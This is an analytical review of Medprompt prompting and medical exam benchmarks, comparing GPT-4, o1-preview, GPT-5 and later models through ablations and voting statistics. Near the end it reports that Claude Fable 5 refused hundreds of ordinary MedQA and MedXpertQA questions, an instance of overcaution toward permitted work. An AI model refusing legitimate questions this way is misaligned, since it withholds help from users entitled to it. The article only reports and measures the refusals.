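| Run | Options in the order A, B, C, D | Letter chosen | Option behind the letter |
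|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Chlamydia*, lupus, tuberculosis, syphilis | A | *Chlamydia* |
| 2 | syphilis, *Chlamydia*, lupus, tuberculosis | B | *Chlamydia* |
| 3 | lupus, tuberculosis, syphilis, *Chlamydia* | D | *Chlamydia* |
| 4 | tuberculosis, syphilis, *Chlamydia*, lupus | B | syphilis |
| 5 | lupus, *Chlamydia*, syphilis, tuberculosis | A | lupus |

Counting letters would give a tie between A and B, so the program has to translate each letter back into its option before the vote. *Chlamydia* then wins with three votes. The published algorithm omits this step, but *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference that rebuilt Medprompt on a small model, states it explicitly. If GPT-4 favoured A when unsure, as it might have in run 5, the shuffling would spread those votes over different options, and they would tend to cancel out.

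### Scores on the nine question sets

Nori and colleagues tested Medprompt on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the six medical subjects of MMLU. They compared its scores with GPT-4's scores from March and those of Google's fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2. The MMLU row below combines the six subjects, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Question set | GPT-4, simple prompt (March 2023) | Med-PaLM 2, best of several methods | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
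|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA | 72.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.3% |

Medprompt's MedQA score rose to 90.6% when it used 20 examples and 11 runs instead of five of each, a gain of about five correct answers out of 1,273. Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 by one question out of 500 on PubMedQA. The two systems tied at 95.2% on MMLU's professional medicine, the subject with USMLE questions.

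The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 is a little unfair to Medprompt, because Google's column lists the best result from several methods for each question set, while GPT-4 used the same method throughout. Medprompt also used only five calls per question, compared with 44 for Med-PaLM 2's ensemble refinement. The simple-prompt column slightly overstates GPT-4's five-shot performance. Nori and colleagues label the column as five-shot, but its figures for PubMedQA, college biology and college medicine are GPT-4's zero-shot scores from March, which were higher.

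Medprompt also helped with questions that don't describe patient cases. With it, GPT-4 answered 73 more MMLU questions correctly than with the simple prompts, and 59 of these were in clinical knowledge, college medicine and anatomy. Only four were in professional medicine, but GPT-4 had made just 17 errors there with the simple prompts. The score on MedMCQA, which has short factual questions, rose by 6.7 points. Chain-of-thought prompting had usually lowered scores on such questions in the earlier experiments, so another part of Medprompt probably made up for the loss.

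### What each part added

In an ablation on MedQA, Nori and colleagues started from a plain prompt and added one part at a time to measure each part's contribution. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, a post published with the study, gives the score at each step. In *OpenMedLM*, Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024) repeated the sequence on Yi 34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, and on more question sets. Scores are percentages, and each row keeps what the previous rows added, except that similar examples replace the random ones.

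| Prompt | GPT-4, MedQA | Yi, MedQA | Yi, MedMCQA | Yi, PubMedQA | Yi, MMLU medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 81.7 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 53.4 | 72.6 |
| Random solved examples | 83.9 | 61.5 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 77.3 |
| Chains of thought | 87.3 | 66.6 | 59.2 | 68.2 | 75.2 |
| Similar examples | 88.4 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 78.7 |
| Vote with choice shuffling | 90.2 | 72.6 | 68.3 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

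For GPT-4, the steps add 2.2, 3.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. Nori and colleagues credit the shuffled vote with 2.2 points, but the last step, from 88.4% to 90.2%, is 1.8. Their figure matches the difference between 88.4% and 90.6%, so it probably includes the move to 20 examples and 11 runs. The smaller steps are hard to distinguish from chance. A gain of 1.1 points is 14 questions, and the standard error of the difference between two tests at this accuracy on separate sets of questions would be about 1.3 points. It is probably smaller here because both prompts were tested on the same questions.

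The 3.4-point gain from chains of thought is more surprising, because Codex and Flan-PaLM had gained nothing on MedQA when their examples included written reasoning. A second test by Nori and colleagues suggests why GPT-4 did. They gave it five fixed examples with reasoning and took no vote. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the chains that clinicians had written for Google's models and 86.9% with chains it had written itself.

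The score with expert chains is almost the same as the 83.9% that GPT-4 reached from random examples with no reasoning. So expert chains appear to have helped GPT-4 as little as they helped Flan-PaLM, and the whole gain depended on who wrote the examples. GPT-4's own chains scored 3.1 points higher than the expert ones, about twice the standard error for separate tests, so the effect is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

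One example in the study is a 22-year-old marathon runner with pain on the right side, whose fourth and fifth ribs don't move properly when he breathes out. The question is which of four muscles would help correct this. The clinicians reason briefly that, of the muscles listed, only the pectoralis minor starts from the third to fifth ribs. In GPT-4's chain, the muscle most directly involved is the internal intercostal, which isn't among the options. The chain then explains how the pectoralis minor can pull on those ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed, and ends with that muscle as the answer.

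Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's chains may suit the model's strengths and weaknesses better, or that the experts' chains may carry assumptions that don't hold for every question. The advantage might also come from length alone. A model imitates the examples it sees, so longer worked chains would lead it to take more steps on the test question. One way to separate these explanations would be to test expert chains as long and detailed as GPT-4's.

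### Why the order of the parts matters

This kind of ablation measures what each part adds to the parts already in place, which can make their effects hard to separate. For Yi on MMLU, adding chains of thought to random examples lowered the score by 2.1 points, and switching to similar examples then raised it by 3.5. Maharjan and colleagues never tested similar examples without chains of thought, so it is impossible to know whether the 3.5-point gain came from the similar examples themselves or from the chains, which may have needed good examples to work.

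Voting shows even more clearly that a component's measured gain depends on the order in which components are added. Suppose a plain prompt scores 80%, chains of thought alone raise this to 84%, voting alone leaves it at 80%, and the two together reach 86%. Adding the chains first credits them with 4 points and voting with 2, whereas adding voting first credits the chains with all 6 points. The assumption that voting alone does nothing is realistic, because plain answers hardly vary between runs. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters answered each MedQA question three times with only a letter, and its answers agreed at least 99% of the time.

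Game theory has a standard way of sharing the credit, the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every possible order. For part $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ parts, with $v(S)$ the score when only the parts in $S$ are present, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In the example above, chains of thought would get 5 points and voting 1. Nori and colleagues mention this method but did not use it, because the number of combinations to test doubles with each added part. Four parts have up to 16 combinations, and they tested five. They ask readers to treat their figures as approximate, and it is sensible to credit chains of thought and voting with about 5 points together.

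Medprompt's components also don't all help every model. *Small Model Syndrome* tested them on Llama-3.1-8B and found that solved examples lowered its score. The model scored 64.0% on MedQA when asked to reason without examples, 60.7% when first given random examples with reasoning, and 61.3% when those examples were similar to the question. Without examples, a vote over five runs with shuffled answer choices raised its score from 62.8% to 64.8% on a sample of 500 questions. This evidence is rather weak, partly because the paper doesn't make clear which MedQA questions the other scores cover. It also reports a score of 47.4% with a plain prompt, which would mean that a single chain of thought added almost 17 points. No other experiment on MedQA found a gain close to that, so some of the plain-prompt answers may have been marked wrong because of their format.

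### Why five votes added so little

By the time the vote came in, a single run was already right about 88% of the time. If five runs made their errors independently, the chance that at least three of them were right would be

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.88^k \, 0.12^{5-k} \approx 0.986$$

If the runs' errors had been independent, voting would have raised Medprompt's score on MedQA to about 98.6%. It scored 90.2%, so voting produced less than a fifth of that gain, and the runs must share most of their errors.

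Voting can change the score only on questions that GPT-4 gets right in some runs and wrong in others. The scores would fit, for example, if GPT-4 always answered 79.3% of the questions correctly, always missed 7.7%, and was right 70% of the time on the remaining 13%. A single run would then score 88.4%. A vote of five would be right 84% of the time on the last group, which would raise the total to 90.2%. Even unlimited votes would raise it only to about 92%, because GPT-4 would still miss the 7.7% that it always gets wrong.

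This mixture would give 91.3% with 11 votes. Nori and colleagues measured 90.6% with that many votes, even though they also used 20 examples, so the real mixture must be less favorable.

The five runs can fail together for several reasons. All five use the same parameters, so a fact that GPT-4 never learned is missing from every chain. Their prompts also contain the same five examples, because the algorithm retrieves these once and then changes only the order of the answer options. And if the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong however many votes it gets.

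Shuffling makes the runs differ more, and tests on a smaller model suggest that much of the benefit of voting comes from this variation. Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, tested voting with and without shuffling on Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha, an open model with medical training. The model scored 64.3% on MedQA with a single chain, 64.1% with a vote over 20 chains that kept the answer options in the same order, and 67.6% with a vote over 20 chains that shuffled them. The effect is not consistent, since shuffling added only 0.2 points on MedQA with five votes.

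On MedMCQA, the same model scored 58.9% with a plain prompt, 55.1% with one chain of thought, and 59.3% with 20 shuffled votes. The votes required more text but only brought accuracy back to about the level of the plain prompt.

Bayarri-Planas and colleagues concluded that the first five votes give most of the gain, and they used five in most of their later experiments. In their results, going from five shuffled votes to 20 added another 1.6 points on average across four question sets and took four times the computation.

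### The share of the newer model

The gain usually reported for Medprompt on MedQA, 8.8 points (from 81.4% to 90.2%), compares scores from two different versions of GPT-4. The original Medprompt used GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, according to Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) in *From Medprompt to o1*. The 81.4% comes from the March study of the first GPT-4. In the 2024 paper, the column with that score is headed "GPT-4-Turbo", but a footnote traces the score to the initial release.

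The ablation makes it possible to separate the two effects, because its first steps repeat prompts that Nori and colleagues had already tried in March:

| Prompt | First GPT-4, March 2023 | Medprompt ablation, November 2023 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78.9% | 81.7% | 2.8 points |
| Five random examples | 81.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 points |
| Full Medprompt | not tested | 90.2% | |

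The ablation's score with five random examples is 2.5 points above the March score. The newer model therefore accounts for about 2.5 points of the 8.8-point gain, or 28%, and Medprompt's other parts added the remaining 6.3. Measured from this higher starting score, the share of errors removed falls from 47% to 39%. The complete method scored 8.5 points higher than a plain prompt on the same model.

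This calculation assumes that the first bars of the ablation are GPT-4 Turbo's scores. Nori and colleagues say they come from their earlier work, but the scores reported there were different, so they must at least have rerun the prompts. Microsoft's November 2024 post *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* supports the assumption, because its cost chart plots GPT-4 Turbo at every step of the same sequence.

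The 2.5-point figure is also uncertain. If the two scores came from separate tests, the standard error of their difference would be 1.5 points. The random examples also came from a different source in March, when Nori and colleagues drew them from the other test questions. This change in source can't have affected the plain prompt, though, and the gap there is about the same.

The other eight question sets have the same mismatch, since GPT-4's simple-prompt scores on them also date from March. Nori and colleagues published no ablation for these sets, so readers cannot tell how much of the 6.7-point gain on MedMCQA, for instance, came from the newer model. The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 is still valid as a comparison of two complete systems, but it is weaker evidence about prompting than the summary suggests.

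### Held-out questions and other exams

Researchers who try many prompts on the same test tend to end up with one that suits that test, as happened with the 29 cues of Liévin and colleagues. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of every question set and did not look at it until the method was final. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these held-out questions and 90.6% on the ones they had worked with, and it scored higher on the held-out questions in six of the nine sets.

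Some of the held-out parts are small, with 20 questions in medical genetics and 27 in anatomy, and the average gives every set the same weight, so its standard error is about 1.2 points. An advantage of more than about two points from tuning is therefore unlikely, but the check can't exclude a smaller one. The check also covers only the design of the prompt, because if GPT-4's training data included MedQA questions, it could just as easily have included the held-out ones.

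Nori and colleagues also applied Medprompt unchanged to eight more question sets. Six were MMLU subjects outside medicine (electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology), and two contained questions in the style of the American nursing exam. The average gain over a plain prompt was 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 points on the nine medical sets. From this they concluded that Medprompt is a general method.

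That conclusion is plausible, since the method contains nothing specific to medicine, but the two figures may not be comparable. The 7.1 points match the average gain over the scores in the column labeled five-shot, each of which is the better of two prompts' results. The average gain on the medical sets would be 7.9 points if measured against the plain-prompt scores from March. A later variant, Medprompt+, scored 90.10% across all 57 subjects of MMLU, which Microsoft compared with 90.04% for Google's Gemini Ultra.

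### The bank of solved questions

Medprompt avoids fine-tuning, but it still needs a training set. Exam benchmarks come with thousands of solved questions in the same style as the test, often from the same sources. A clinic using the method would first have to collect questions like its own, with reliable answers. Bayarri-Planas's group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which also worked on the Aloe family of open medical models, built a large example bank for its version of Medprompt. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports that the bank held 192,084 examples from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA, with reasoning written by Llama-3.1-70B.

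The contents of the bank seem to matter more than how it is searched. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues compared four embedding models, ranging from 109 million to 7 billion parameters, and none was consistently best. Adding a second model to re-sort the retrieved examples didn't reliably help.

Changing the bank had larger effects. A bank made from each set's validation questions gave 69.6% on MedQA and 59.6% on MedMCQA. Switching to the much larger training sets, with chains written by Llama-3.1-70B, raised the MedMCQA score by 7.2 points but lowered the MedQA score by 1.3. Using the same training questions with chains written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised MedQA by 3.6 points compared with Llama's chains, and MedMCQA by only 0.7.

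A likely explanation is that the examples help in different ways on the two sets. MedMCQA has some 180,000 short questions, so there is a fair chance that one of the five nearest tests the same fact and puts something close to the answer in the prompt. Yi's scores fit this, since similar examples added 6.5 points on MedMCQA and 2.9 on MedQA. A MedQA case with a dozen details rarely has such a close match, so the model mostly learns a way of reasoning from the examples, and better-written chains help more. This would also explain how Medprompt could raise GPT-4's scores on factual questions even though chains of thought tend to lower scores on such questions. The evidence is indirect, because the first switch changed the author of the chains as well as the size of the bank.

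When the example bank is small, even the most similar examples may not be very similar to the question. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested Medprompt on 36 patient cases from a medical reference manual, drawing the examples from about 30% of them (around 11 cases). The models had to work through each case in stages, choosing from lists of options. Medprompt raised GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests from 30.8% to 50.7%, but lowered its score for listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%. The nearest examples had no consistent advantage over random ones, as might be expected with so few to choose from.

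Few of these differences were statistically significant. The main score was the share of correct options that the model selected, with no penalty for extra ones, so a prompt that led GPT-4o to order more tests would have looked like an improvement. Chai and Zomorrodi report other measures separately for this reason. Even so, their results give reason not to assume that gains on MedQA carry over to tasks with a different format and few solved cases.

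Most questions from doctors and patients don't come with a list of options, so Medprompt's shuffling and simple vote can't be used on them. Nori and colleagues propose two replacements but did not test either. A program could pick the answer whose vector is closest to those of all the other answers, or the model could read all its answers and choose among them, much as in ensemble refinement.

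## Medprompt on GPT-4 compared with reasoning models given little prompting

Medprompt needed a bank of solved questions, a search through that bank and five calls to GPT-4 per answer to reach 90.2% on MedQA. In November 2024, a year after publishing the method, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *From Medprompt to o1* that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 96.0% on the same questions. They concluded that models trained to reason have less need of elaborate prompts. The conclusion holds up fairly well, but the gap is smaller than it looks, because the 96.0% probably comes from a vote over 15 runs and o1-preview was also a newer model than GPT-4.

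### The published scores

Nori and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4o on a plain prompt and with GPT-4 using Medprompt. The last column below gives o1-preview's lead over Medprompt as a number of questions.

| Question set | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4 with Medprompt | o1-preview | Lead over Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% | 74 of 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% | 201 of 4,183 |
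| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% | 15 of 275 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% | −6 of 265 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1 of 100 |
| MMLU anatomy | 88.2% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 5 of 135 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 97.4% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 5 of 272 |
| MMLU college biology | 95.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 1 of 144 |
| MMLU college medicine | 85.6% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 2 of 173 |

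On MedQA, o1-preview had an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 9.8% for GPT-4 with Medprompt, a reduction of 59%. The 5.8-point difference is nearly six times the standard error calculated as if the models had taken separate tests, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain it. On MedMCQA, o1-preview led by 4.8 points but made only 23% fewer errors. This is consistent with reasoning helping less on short factual questions, although faulty answer keys would have the same effect.

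Medprompt still led o1-preview in MMLU's clinical knowledge subject, by six questions, or about one standard error. Across all six subjects, o1-preview finished eight questions ahead out of 1,089. In professional medicine, GPT-4o with a plain prompt got about one more question right than o1-preview.

A stranger exception comes from the official USMLE self-assessments, on which Nori and colleagues tested the models without Medprompt. On Step 1, o1-preview scored 92.4% and GPT-4o 87.5%. On Step 2, they scored 93.4% and 91.8%. On Step 3, they scored 80.7% and 80.6%, and the first GPT-4 had scored 81.3%. Step 3 questions aren't generally too hard for o1-preview, since Step 3 was its best stage on the separate USMLE sample exam, at 96.4%. The similar scores from three models of quite different strength are more likely due to something in the self-assessment set, such as missing images or wrong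 answer keys, than to a limit on what reasoning can do.

### The Japanese licensing exam

MedQA has been public since 2020, so its questions may be in a model's training data. Nori and colleagues therefore built a new test set from Japan's February 2024 national medical licensing exam, which took place after o1-preview's training data ended. They dropped questions with images and questions with several correct answers, which left 275 with five options each. The models were tested in Japanese. Candidates usually need about 80% to pass. They also fail if they choose four or more "forbidden" options, a rule that Nori and colleagues did not apply.

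The published score for o1-preview is 98.2%, or 270 correct answers. This is good evidence that memorized test questions don't explain most of its ability, although it covers only one exam, which presumably resembles earlier ones.

The comparison with Medprompt is less clear. The score table gives 92.7% both for GPT-4o with a plain prompt and for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. But in a chart of the same exam, Microsoft labels the Medprompt bars "GPT-4o", and Nori and colleagues write that Medprompt improved GPT-4o's result. If it did, GPT-4o with Medprompt scored above 92.7%, and o1-preview's lead over the best prompted model was smaller than the 5.5 points in the table.

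Nori and colleagues also split the exam into short questions and long ones, which usually describe a patient. They report that o1-preview did better on the long ones and suggest that it can make more use of its reasoning there. The evidence for this is weak. In Microsoft's chart, the advantage on long questions is about two points for a single run of o1-preview, and it disappears when the answer is chosen by a vote across several runs. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, also did about a point better on the long questions with a plain prompt.

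### How little prompting o1-preview received

Nori and colleagues say o1-preview achieved its scores with "simple 0-shot prompting". Their zero-shot template has one sentence introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then the question, its options and the word "Answer".

Two other passages are inconsistent with a single run using this template. Microsoft's post labels the charted o1-preview results "0 shot ensemble", which implies a vote over several runs. Nori and colleagues, in their discussion of cost, attribute a 96% MedQA score to a vote over five runs.

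A heatmap in their appendix makes it possible to work out what happened. It gives o1-preview's score with the plain prompt, apparently the mean of three runs, and the change from that score under other strategies. The third column of figures below adds the change for one of these strategies, a vote over 15 runs with a more detailed prompt. That prompt describes the exam, tells the model to "think deeply and thoroughly" and asks it to answer with only a letter. The MMLU row combines the six medical subjects.

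| Question set | GPT-4 with Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt, one run | o1-preview, detailed prompt, 15-run vote | o1-preview, published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Japanese exam | 92.7% | 95.6% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | 94.3% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The last two columns agree to within 0.1 points in every row, which rounding can explain. A 15-run vote with the plain prompt would also give 96.0% on MedQA, but only 83.4% on MedMCQA and 97.1% on the Japanese exam. The published scores therefore most likely come from a 15-run vote with the detailed prompt, using three times as many runs as Medprompt.

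With a plain prompt, o1-preview scores 94.9% on MedQA. That is 4.7 points above GPT-4 with Medprompt, or about 60 more questions answered correctly, with 48% fewer errors. The lead is about four and a half times its standard error, and o1-preview used one run, compared with Medprompt's five. Taking a vote over five o1-preview runs with the same plain prompt would raise its score to 95.6%.

On the other sets, the single-run result is much closer to Medprompt's. The lead on MedMCQA falls by half, to 2.3 points, but is probably still real because the set is so large. On MMLU, the 0.3-point difference is about three questions, so the two are level. On the Japanese exam, the lead is about eight questions, or roughly one and a half standard errors, and could be chance.

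The USMLE practice scores seem to come from a different procedure. A 15-run vote with the detailed prompt gave o1-preview 93.2% on the self-assessment as a whole. The published scores for its three steps (92.4%, 93.4% and 80.7%) could average 93.2% only if nearly all the questions belonged to Step 2. The plain-prompt score of 91.8% is consistent with them if Step 3 supplies between about 5% and 13% of the questions. The step scores therefore look like single runs with a plain prompt, and the flat result on Step 3 comes from a small part of the set.

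### What else changed between the models

o1-preview came out ten months after GPT-4 Turbo, the model Medprompt used to reach 90.2%, so general improvements over that time could explain part of the gap.

GPT-4o is a closer match to o1-preview, since Nori and colleagues used its August 2024 version. With Medprompt, it scored about 92% on MedQA, about three points below o1-preview's score from a single run. The two models were 10.5 points apart when given the same plain prompt, so Medprompt closed about 70% of the gap.

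Most of that improvement may not require Medprompt either. Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, tested the instruction model GPT-4o with the two-pass "Let's think step by step" prompt that Liévin and colleagues had used on InstructGPT. With one chain, no solved examples and no vote, GPT-4o scored 91.0% on MedQA and answered 1,023 of the 1,089 medical MMLU questions correctly (93.9%). GPT-4 Turbo, released less than a year before GPT-4o, had scored 90.2% and 94.3% with all of Medprompt.

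This also suggests that a single chain of thought raised GPT-4o's MedQA score by about 6.6 points, from 84.4% with the plain prompt. Codex and Flan-PaLM had gained nothing from the same change. The two GPT-4o scores come from different studies and possibly different versions of the model, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is about five times the standard error.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o answers immediately with a letter, whereas o1-preview generates hidden reasoning tokens whatever the prompt. The 10.5-point gap between them therefore includes the benefit of reasoning before answering, which a short instruction can also give GPT-4o. The gap is 3.9 points when GPT-4o writes out one chain of thought and o1-preview is run once. Reasoning training may account for all of this smaller gap, or the gap may reflect greater medical knowledge in o1-preview.

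Later models add to the doubt. In *From Small to Large* (September 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 14 models on MedQA with the same prompt and a temperature of zero. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, both instruction models, scored 89.9% and 88.8%, close to GPT-4 with Medprompt. Qwen 3.5 35B reached 91.9% with its reasoning mode switched off. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that models with no separate reasoning channel write their chain of thought in the visible answer, so these models may still have reasoned before answering. But they had neither Medprompt's examples nor its vote, and at least two of them had no special training to reason at length. A good part of the progress since 2023 must therefore come from something other than Medprompt's methods or that training.

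Reasoning models have become much smaller. In the same test, Qwen 3.5 9B, which has nine billion parameters, also scored 91.9% in its reasoning mode. Its lead over GPT-4 with Medprompt is small enough to be due to chance, but a hospital could run a model of this size on its own hardware.

### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

In the study by Florea and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, 4.8 points above GPT-4o, with both models given the step-by-step prompt. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested models with plain questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They sent each model a single message with no examples and no request to reason, and asked only that the answer letter appear on the last line. GPT-5 scored 96.0%, two more correct answers than with the step-by-step prompt, so that prompt had no visible benefit for GPT-5.

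MedXpertQA has ten options per question, which leaves more room for scores to differ. The ranges in the table cover its two categories of text question, "reasoning" and "understanding".

| Model | Prompt | MedQA | MedXpertQA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Let's think step by step" | 91.0% | 29.5–30.6% |
| GPT-5 | "Let's think step by step" | 95.8% | 54.8–57.0% |
| GPT-5 | Letter on the last line | 96.0% | 54.6% |
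| Claude Opus 4.6 | Letter on the last line | 94.3% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Letter on the last line | 95.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Fable 5, all questions | Letter on the last line | 79.7% | 57.7% |
| Claude Fable 5, answered questions only | Letter on the last line | 96.6% | 66.1% |

GPT-5's lead of 25 to 26 points over GPT-4o on MedXpertQA is the strongest sign that asking a model to reason does not make up for whatever changed between the two models. GPT-4o also wrote chains of thought, but answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. The gap should be read with caution, because the filter that Zuo and colleagues applied may have made the remaining questions unusually hard for models of GPT-4o's generation.

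Florea and colleagues credit GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o to better reasoning, noting that GPT-5 improved less on sets that mostly test recall. But GPT-4o already scored above 90% on those sets, which left little room to improve. MedXpertQA is a better check because both of its categories are hard. GPT-5 gained 26.3 points on the reasoning questions and 25.3 on the understanding questions. If the improvement were mainly in multi-step reasoning, the gain on the reasoning questions should be clearly larger. Broader medical knowledge would explain these results just as well.

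On the six medical subjects of MMLU, GPT-5 got 1,045 questions right, compared with 1,027 for GPT-4 with Medprompt. But in clinical knowledge, GPT-5 got two fewer right.

A model's score can fall for reasons unrelated to medicine. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused 222 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. When Okonkwo and colleagues counted refusals as errors, it scored 79.7%, below even GPT-4 with a simple five-example prompt. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%. Leaving out refusals doesn't seem to have inflated that score by removing hard questions. The other three models all correctly answered the same 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so most of the refused questions were easy. Even if Fable 5 had answered every refused question correctly, it would have scored only 97.2%. The correction is less certain on MedXpertQA, where Fable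 5 refused 305 questions and the other models also missed many of the questions it missed.

The "direct-answer" prompt in this study also allows reasoning, because the answer letter goes on the last line and a model can write an explanation before it. In a published example about an injured infant, Fable 5 discussed the signs of abuse and the unstable vital signs before choosing a CT scan.

Apart from such special cases, MedQA scores hardly changed for two years. On Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), as archived in April 2026, the full version of o1 was still first at 96.52%. GPT-5 was fourth at 96.32%, and the top nine models were within half a point of each other. In the September 2026 test by Nananukul and Kejriwal, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, released that summer, shared the top score of 94.7%, about the same as o1-preview's single run in 2024. They also matched o1-preview's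 published score on MedMCQA, with 83.8% on a sample of 1,000 questions. The prompt in that test may not have been entirely plain, since the study describes each model as running "with its inherent reasoning capability and with chain-of-thought reasoning". Scores this close together suggest that most of the remaining errors are in the questions or their answer keys.

A few results from the fall of 2026 are higher still. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions and a model called Jev 1.14 scored 98% and 99% on MedQA, 92% and 93% on MedMCQA, and 76% and 77% on the text questions of MedXpertQA. The MedXpertQA scores are some 20 points above GPT-5's. Psychologists call fast, intuitive judgment "System 1", so these models presumably answer without a long chain of reasoning. If so, long reasoning is no longer necessary for the best exam scores. Scores this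 far above the level at which other leading models stalled could also mean that the models had trained on the same or very similar questions.

An earlier comparison instead favored the reasoning model. *Jev in Medicine* (September 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. The two were level on PubMedQA, but Jev was behind on exam questions and further behind on complex diagnostic cases. In DiagnosisArena, a set of such cases, GPT-6 Sol was right on 237 cases that Jev got wrong, and Jev was right on 30 that GPT-6 Sol got wrong. By the paired calculation, that net difference of 207 cases is about 13 times its standard error. Fast models may have caught up on exams before catching up on harder diagnoses, although Jev 1.14 may also be a better model than the version in this test.

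PubMedQA is the only dataset from the original Medprompt study on which newer models have made no clear progress. Nori and colleagues left it out of their comparison with o1-preview. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 82.0% on its 500 test questions. In September 2026, Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 81.6%, GPT-5.6 Luna 78.0% and GPT-6 Sol 78.2%. On a larger version with 1,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 71.7%, and Fable 5 scored 81.3% on the questions it answered. None of the newer models scored higher than GPT-4 with Medprompt, though the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

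The "maybe" answers account for much of the difficulty. GPT-6 Sol answered "maybe" on only about 14 of the 55 questions labelled that way in the answer key. An abstract doesn't state how much doubt the annotators required before they chose "maybe" over "yes", and a model can't work this out by thinking longer. Medprompt's solved examples show some of the annotators' choices, which may be why GPT-4, a 2023 model, remains competitive on this set. Med-PaLM 2's score on the same set rose after Singhal and colleagues revised its prompt, which would fit this explanation. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by giving a current reasoning model the same examples.

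## Experiments that add prompting to reasoning models

Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4 using Medprompt doesn't show whether the older techniques still help a model that reasons unprompted. When tests added them to o1-preview, voting over several runs helped on every benchmark, while solved examples were as likely to hurt as to help. On a benchmark of hard questions published in July 2026, every added method raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This is weaker evidence for more prompting than it looks, because much of the rise probably comes from how the questions were chosen and how the answers without added methods were scored.

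### OpenAI's advice

OpenAI has advised against chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts for its reasoning models since it released the first one. According to VentureBeat's *How to prompt on OpenAI o1*, the company's documentation recommended simple, direct prompts without requests for a chain of thought, because the model already reasons internally. OpenAI added that familiar techniques such as solved examples "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it." It later advised users of the same family of models to avoid the phrase "think step by step" and to give high-level guidance rather than precise instructions, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*.

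By 2026 this advice had become less prominent. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to prompting reasoning models, uses o3 and o4-mini as its examples, and by May 2026 the company had filed it under "Legacy APIs". OpenAI's more general guide, *Prompt engineering*, still distinguished between reasoning models and GPT models in July 2026. It describes reasoning models as generating an internal chain of thought, and says that GPT models "benefit from more explicit instructions".

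The advice covers every kind of task, and "may not enhance" is a much weaker claim than "can hinder". Experiments are needed to test whether either claim holds for medical questions.

### Prompt variants on o1-preview

Nori and colleagues tested Medprompt's main parts on o1-preview one at a time. They ran each test three times and reported the mean and the spread, because OpenAI fixed the model's temperature at 1.0, which makes its answers vary from run to run.

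Adding five solved examples to the prompt lowered accuracy on MedQA, a drop the paper calls significant. On the other benchmarks, examples sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and the average effect was negative. The paper suggests that several similar examples may have confused the model. OpenAI's documentation also warned that too much added context can reduce performance.

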